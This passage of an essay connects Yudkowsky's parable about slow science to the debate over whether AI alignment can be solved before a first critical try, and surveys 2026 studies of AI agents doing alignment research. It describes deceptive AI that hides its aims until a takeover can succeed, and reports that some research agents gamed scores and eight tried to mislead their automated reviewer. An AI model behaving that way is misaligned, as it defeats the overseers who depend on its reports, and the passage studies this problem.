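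Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in biomedical research. They found 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that compares articles by wording and subject keywords to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They compared publication rates in those subfields with rates in 31,142 others, where a similar scientist was still alive.

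After a scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years, the increase had offset the loss. Most of the growth came from people who had been working in other fields and did not build on the dead scientist's work. Their papers were often important, and the increase was about 38% among papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations.

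Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. They think outsiders did not want to challenge a leading figure in the field. If so, capable people had been leaving good work undone, sometimes for years, which supports Jeffreyssai's suspicion that the social side of science delays progress. However, the newcomers wrote correspondingly less in their old fields, so science as a whole did not produce more papers.

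The results also concern which problems people work on, while Planck was talking about whether they accept a new theory, where the evidence is less favorable to him. Azoulay and colleagues cite three earlier studies of whether established scientists are slower than novices to accept major new theories, and report little empirical support for the idea. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which examines how researchers responded to the rise of deep learning, argues that resistance often depends on people's position and influence, not on age alone.

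In a newer survey, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers rated project ideas generated by AI systems. They preferred ideas that resembled their own work, with a coefficient of 1.28 in a comparison of ideas rated by the same person. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas but did not rate their quality lower. Specialists have good reasons to stay close to a familiar subject, and a survey of preferences can't show how long anyone takes to change their mind. Still, this problem differs from the one in Jeffreyssai's drill, because these scientists could recognize a good idea quickly and decide not to work on it.

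### Attempts to teach the skill

Jeffreyssai drills his students in quick, careful thought. In *A Sense That More Is Possible* (March 2009), Yudkowsky asked why there were schools of martial arts but no "rationality dojos", and said he wanted people to practise reasoning as systematically as athletes practise a sport. He did not claim to have mastered the art himself. He wrote, "I am no beisutsukai," explaining that one person working alone can develop only so much of it.

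He thought the main obstacle was that it is hard to test whether the training works. Martial artists can tell when they have hit someone, and their schools can compete against each other. The tests he had in mind for rationality were much slower, such as giving half the students one version of a three-month course and half another, then surveying them five years later.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, began teaching workshops of about four days in 2012. The LessWrong discussion *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* covers its attempts to measure the results. In a 2015 study, participants' conscientiousness rose by 0.24 standard deviations and their neuroticism fell by 0.17. The rise in conscientiousness would move an average participant to about the 59th percentile. In 2016 CFAR surveyed its former participants and judged that it had played a significant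 part in moving 18% of them to a substantially better and high-impact path.

These effects are modest but possibly worthwhile for a four-day course. However, they are self-reported, and none of them measures whether anyone solved hard problems faster. Dan, a CFAR staff member, wrote in the discussion that he saw the personality measures mainly as a check that the workshops did something. The results arrived months later, were too noisy to compare individual workshops, and were only loosely related to what CFAR wanted to teach.

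Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, later explained why she thought it had not got further. In *Comment reply*, which she calls personal guesswork, she says the workshops provided real value to many people, but that CFAR did too little to test its techniques on problems in the outside world. Staff kept the lessons that seemed convincing and that students liked, which she calls "guessing the student's password". Brennan does much the same when he shouts "less than a second" because his teacher seems to want that answer, though at CFAR the teachers were guessing what the students wanted.

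Salamon gives the example of internal double crux, a technique in which people hold a conversation between their gut expectations and their explicit beliefs. She had hoped it would help them reason better. CFAR featured it prominently, partly because it often persuaded people to take the risks of AI seriously. She now suspects that many used it to talk themselves into things. One man who had burned out working on AI safety returned to it after a session, then burned out again about a year later.

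Another former instructor is blunter in *Creating a truly formidable Art* (2021), written after a gathering where people from CFAR's past reviewed the decade. He recalls running a roughly weekly rationality dojo for about a year, and doubts that it moved anyone meaningfully closer to becoming a beisutsukai. He would now begin by teaching students to quiet their minds, and thinks they might never need to learn Bayes's theorem. CFAR has returned to teaching. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*, by Davis_Kingsley and pregreene, mentions two workshops in late 2025 and early 2026 and announces another for autumn 2026.

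In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky had suggested practicing more directly, by reasoning from scant evidence about questions whose answers one will later learn. He thought small prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might work for this. A reader recommended Zendo, a game in which players guess a hidden rule. The detective game Clue has only 324 possible solutions, all equally likely at the start, while Zendo has far more possible rules. Zendo players therefore get some practice in coming up with hypotheses, which *Faster Than Science* identifies as the hard part. But another player made up the rule, and a person can guess it within an evening.

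A series of problem-solving exercises on LessWrong has also adopted the quantum gravity assignment in *Class Project* as an aspiration. Its designer thinks an art of rationality is probably incomplete if it does not help people solve hard open problems faster than science does, but expects that people would usually need expertise in the field as well and is not sure the goal is achievable.

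## The argument that AI alignment cannot wait for ordinary science

*The Failures of Eld Science* never mentions AI, but within two weeks Yudkowsky was applying its reasoning to problems where a late answer could be a disaster. The delay that Jeffreyssai complains about in the story did little harm.

The full argument about AI came later than the parable. Science corrects itself by failing and trying again, but a failure with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, might leave nobody to try again. Companies may build one soon. Researchers must therefore use whatever evidence they can get beforehand to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Otherwise, development has to stop.

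### From a slow answer to a fatal one

Three days after the story, in *When Science Can't Help*, Yudkowsky described a theory he had held at eighteen, that consciousness depends on time loops hidden in quantum gravity. The theory made testable predictions, so under the ideal he calls Science, he could have spent ten years testing it, admitted his error, and still counted as a good scientist.

When a reader asked why he cared about untestable questions, Yudkowsky answered that science rarely gets an easily tested question wrong, and that the trouble is with questions that will matter enormously later but that nobody can practically test now. His main example was cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Nobody expects today's technology to revive a frozen mammal either way, so by Bayes's rule the lack of a revival so far barely changes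 the odds that cryonics works.

Yudkowsky closed with a joke about an experiment whose negative result is the extinction of the human species, after which the theory's proponents are "scientifically required to relinquish" it. He did not name AI there, though it is a likely target given his job. The next day, in *Science Isn't Strict Enough*, he wrote that a mistake in science wastes at worst a couple of decades because another experiment will correct it, but nobody could run another experiment after extinction.

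Yudkowsky connected the story to AI about a week later, in *My Childhood Role Model*. He had just published a tale in which a civilization with thousands of Einsteins, standing in for a superintelligence, thinks for decades about very little data. He cited Jeffreyssai's 5,760 insights a month to argue that one machine could match that civilization. He conceded that humans cannot think that efficiently, because they evolved to hunt deer and argue over the meat, but a machine built for thinking would not have that handicap.

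Jeffreyssai used the number to raise his students' ambitions, while in this argument it suggests how far a machine might outpace the people overseeing it. The arithmetic is no sounder here, but a machine with even part of that advantage would give them little time to notice a mistake.

### One attempt and a time limit

*AGI Ruin*, from June 2022, is Yudkowsky's fullest list of the difficulties of alignment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human mental work. Yudkowsky expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks that with a textbook from the future containing the simple methods that work, they might be able to build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

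He illustrates what such a textbook might contain with an example from AI history. Most neural networks once used a complicated function, the sigmoid, to process signals at each unit. A far simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, works much better in networks with many layers, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. This resembles the physicists' failure in the story, though Yudkowsky does not make the comparison. Researchers survived using the sigmoid for so long, but he fears that they will face superintelligence with equally poor methods.

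In the version on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, Yudkowsky locates most of the danger in the "first critical try", the first time anyone operates an AI that could kill everybody if its aims were wrong. People can learn from weaker systems before that point, but nobody would survive a fatal error to learn from it. An invented example shows how much retries matter. If twenty independent approaches each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Someone who can try only one has a 10% chance.

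Yudkowsky also argues that there is a time limit. The chips that train AI are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. If the leaders hold back, they only delay the danger. He thinks that a single attempt or a deadline would be a grave threat by historical standards, even without the other.

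Any date for the deadline is a forecast. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI wrote that AI that can do anything a human can now seems within reach because of recent progress. The date affects only the urgency of the one-attempt argument. If superintelligence were two centuries away, ordinary science would have plenty of time to prepare.

### From faster thinking to a halt

In 2008 Yudkowsky's remedy was better thinking, which he hoped to teach to future recruits for his institute. By 2022 he still described success as a technical achievement, in which somebody aligns an AI powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was an AI that could destroy all the world's GPUs, though he said he did not advocate this. He also thought nobody was on course to achieve such a success. He wrote that the field could not recognize real progress if it happened, and that a billion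 dollars in funding would mostly produce noise.

He had already noted in *AGI Ruin* that a complete worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software would lift the time limit. In a March 2023 article for *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. Their chapter on how companies approach alignment is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to *Resources for Chapter 11*, part of the book's online supplement.

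Jeffreyssai scorned physicists for allowing themselves thirty years to understand quantum mechanics, yet Yudkowsky now wants to give alignment researchers at least that long. The two positions are compatible. The physicists had no deadline, whereas alignment researchers are racing against people who build more powerful systems, and a halt would slow those people down. This is an interpretation, since Yudkowsky does not return to the story to explain the change. A halt would only give researchers more time, however. Whenever development resumed, people would still face a first critical try, so the case for stopping also depends on how much they could learn in the interval.

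### How much weaker systems can teach

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, accepts much of this. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that this could happen without a clear warning, and that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can, in his view, study small models of alignment failures, find out which methods work, and proceed much as they do in other fields. He thinks the greater difficulty is institutional, because nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds the next system.

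Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives the most direct recent statement of the empirical case in a September 2025 post, *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI into a harmless "before" and a lethal "after", while real capabilities have grown continuously and at different rates for different skills. If that continues, he argues, people will see increasingly severe accidents long before one could kill everybody, and will have better AI to help with defence and research. He calls the book's view "anti empirical" because it seems no success with existing systems could count against it.

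Yudkowsky answers that the failures that matter may not appear in weaker systems. An AI that would deceive its makers has no reason to attempt a takeover until it expects to succeed. In *AGI Ruin* he guesses that about half the problems of superintelligence would first appear after deliberate deception does. Researchers could try to produce these later problems in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on a far more capable system.

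The book's supplement, quoted at length in the comments on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, compares testing whether an AI is safe to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a safe dictator. If you put Bob in charge of a town for a while, he would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so his good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. A simulation convincing enough to fool an AI might help, but designing one would require a theory of how the AI thinks, and nobody could fully test that theory in advance.

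Barak replied that there will be many Bobs, who will start with an intern's tasks, then manage teams, and perhaps later actually run a town and then a province. For the danger to stay hidden, they would all have to conceal their intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. He finds that very unlikely, and thinks that if humanity fails, it will have "had many shots and missed them all".

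Another commenter described how it could happen anyway. Suppose that AIs can hide their aims reliably once they reach some level of ability, but can take over only at a much higher one. Researchers could then catch and study only incompetent deceivers, those below the first level. The researchers' methods would have to work on AIs at every level above it.

So gradual progress doesn't guarantee gradual warning. Barak's argument requires AI systems to show a tendency to deceive before they become skilled at concealing it, which is plausible if they improve in small steps and blunder often. But this is a prediction about future systems, and the disagreement is hard to settle with present ones. When someone proposed treating the difficulty of alignment as an empirical question on Arbital, a website for explaining such ideas, Yudkowsky (2016) was already nervous about whether anybody could test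 their difference of opinion before the critical stage. When Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change the other side's expectations, one participant suggested failure rates near zero on today's safety tests, or a full understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, but added that even that would probably not change their overall view.

### Whether people can reason their way there without tests

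If experiments on weak systems are not enough, researchers have to rely on reasoning for the rest. The 2015 essay *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* attacks this step. Its author had been running a reading group for Yudkowsky's collected essays, and quit after deciding that the ones on quantum physics and AI drew firm conclusions from thought experiments alone. The essay argues that a thought experiment can show people that they are confused, but only data should change their beliefs.

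The essay uses asteroid defence as its model for handling a threat to humanity. People built telescopes to find the orbits of dangerous asteroids, sent probes and collected meteorites to learn what asteroids are made of, and fired high-speed projectiles to estimate the damage from an impact. The author wanted similar work on AI, such as experiments on how systems represent their goals and which methods of confining them work.

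One reader replied that this was also an argument by analogy, and that nobody can run a controlled trial on universes with and without MIRI. People who insist on experiments may also end up studying whatever is easy to test. Asteroid defence also differs from AI in a way that favours Yudkowsky. Engineers can test the parts of an asteroid defence separately because an asteroid does not behave differently when someone is watching it, whereas he fears that an AI would.

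Still, he had conceded the essay's main point seven years earlier. In *Science Isn’t Strict Enough*, he compared reasoning without overwhelming evidence to mathematics, where "a single error in a hundred steps can carry you anywhere". Another post from that month, *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science* (Yudkowsky, 2008), suggested that people who lose their trust in the sanity of those around them become better at judging strange ideas on their merits. Robin Hanson made a related objection in a comment on that post, saying he thought the results vary more widely, with some people becoming more rational and others more deluded.

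This unreliability is a reason to distrust any untested plan for controlling a superintelligence, and equally a reason to doubt that disaster is nearly certain. A Lawfare review of the 2025 book raises the second point, calling the book's central thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. But supporting a ban does not require near-certainty, since someone who put the chance of extinction at one in ten could still think a single untested attempt reckless.

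### Whether AI can do the research in time

Researchers might also beat the deadline by having AI do the work. This has gone furthest in mathematics. When OpenAI released *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026, it reported that the model had scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematical problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

These results are good evidence that a hard problem can stay unsolved for a long time because nobody has thought about it well enough, which is what Jeffreyssai believes about physics. They also fit his condition that the evidence must already be available, since a proof needs no experiment. This comparison is again an interpretation, since the story is about physicists. But mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and a failed attempt wastes only their time. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether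 a superintelligence will stay obedient once it could take over.

Some alignment problems do come with a usable score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of five AI agents to work on ten failures, among them deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

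(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across several tests, so a method that brought no improvement on even a single test scored zero overall.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also did better than the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison was unequal, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

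That inequality matters for Yudkowsky's argument because the agents succeeded by failing quickly and often. They sped up the ordinary method of science in a setting where every failure was harmless and measured. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have no target to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a test. They also worry that dangerous behaviour may emerge only over days of work, which would slow each experiment and let progress in alignment fall behind progress in capability.

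In a trial closer to the real task, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the early version's score on a simulated behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes each generation of AI can help align the next. But neither model was capable of taking over the world, and the two had similar scores on a general index of capability, 156 and 158.

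The agents also cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about what it was doing. Barak could reasonably cite this as misbehaviour that surfaces early enough to study. Yudkowsky could answer that the figure includes only the cheating that was detected, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

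Much of alignment research has no metric to optimize, so someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can do this, using 92 pairs of AI-written safety proposals that experienced researchers had rated. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The margin of error was about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than the 50% expected from guessing. The estimate for human researchers was 77%.

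The human figure is less reassuring than it looks because Baig and colleagues counted only confident ratings, made after discussion, for pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the discussions, agreement was about 53%. That lower figure lends some support to Yudkowsky's complaint that the field cannot recognize progress, although a reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* calculated that the raters had only about ten minutes per proposal. Nobody knows which proposals would have worked, so the test can measure agreement with experts but not whether the experts are right.

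Other studies from 2026 find a similar weakness outside safety research. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computer science, using only the literature up to the end of 2025. The proposals were closer to the directions that human researchers pursued in 2026 than to the concrete approaches those researchers took. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI marked the AI proposals down most on their chance of success.

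Judgment of this kind can improve with training. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a model trained to choose between possible next steps in long tasks. Its advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. The researchers determined which choice was better from what happened afterwards, but nobody can collect such a record in advance for the decision that worries Yudkowsky most.
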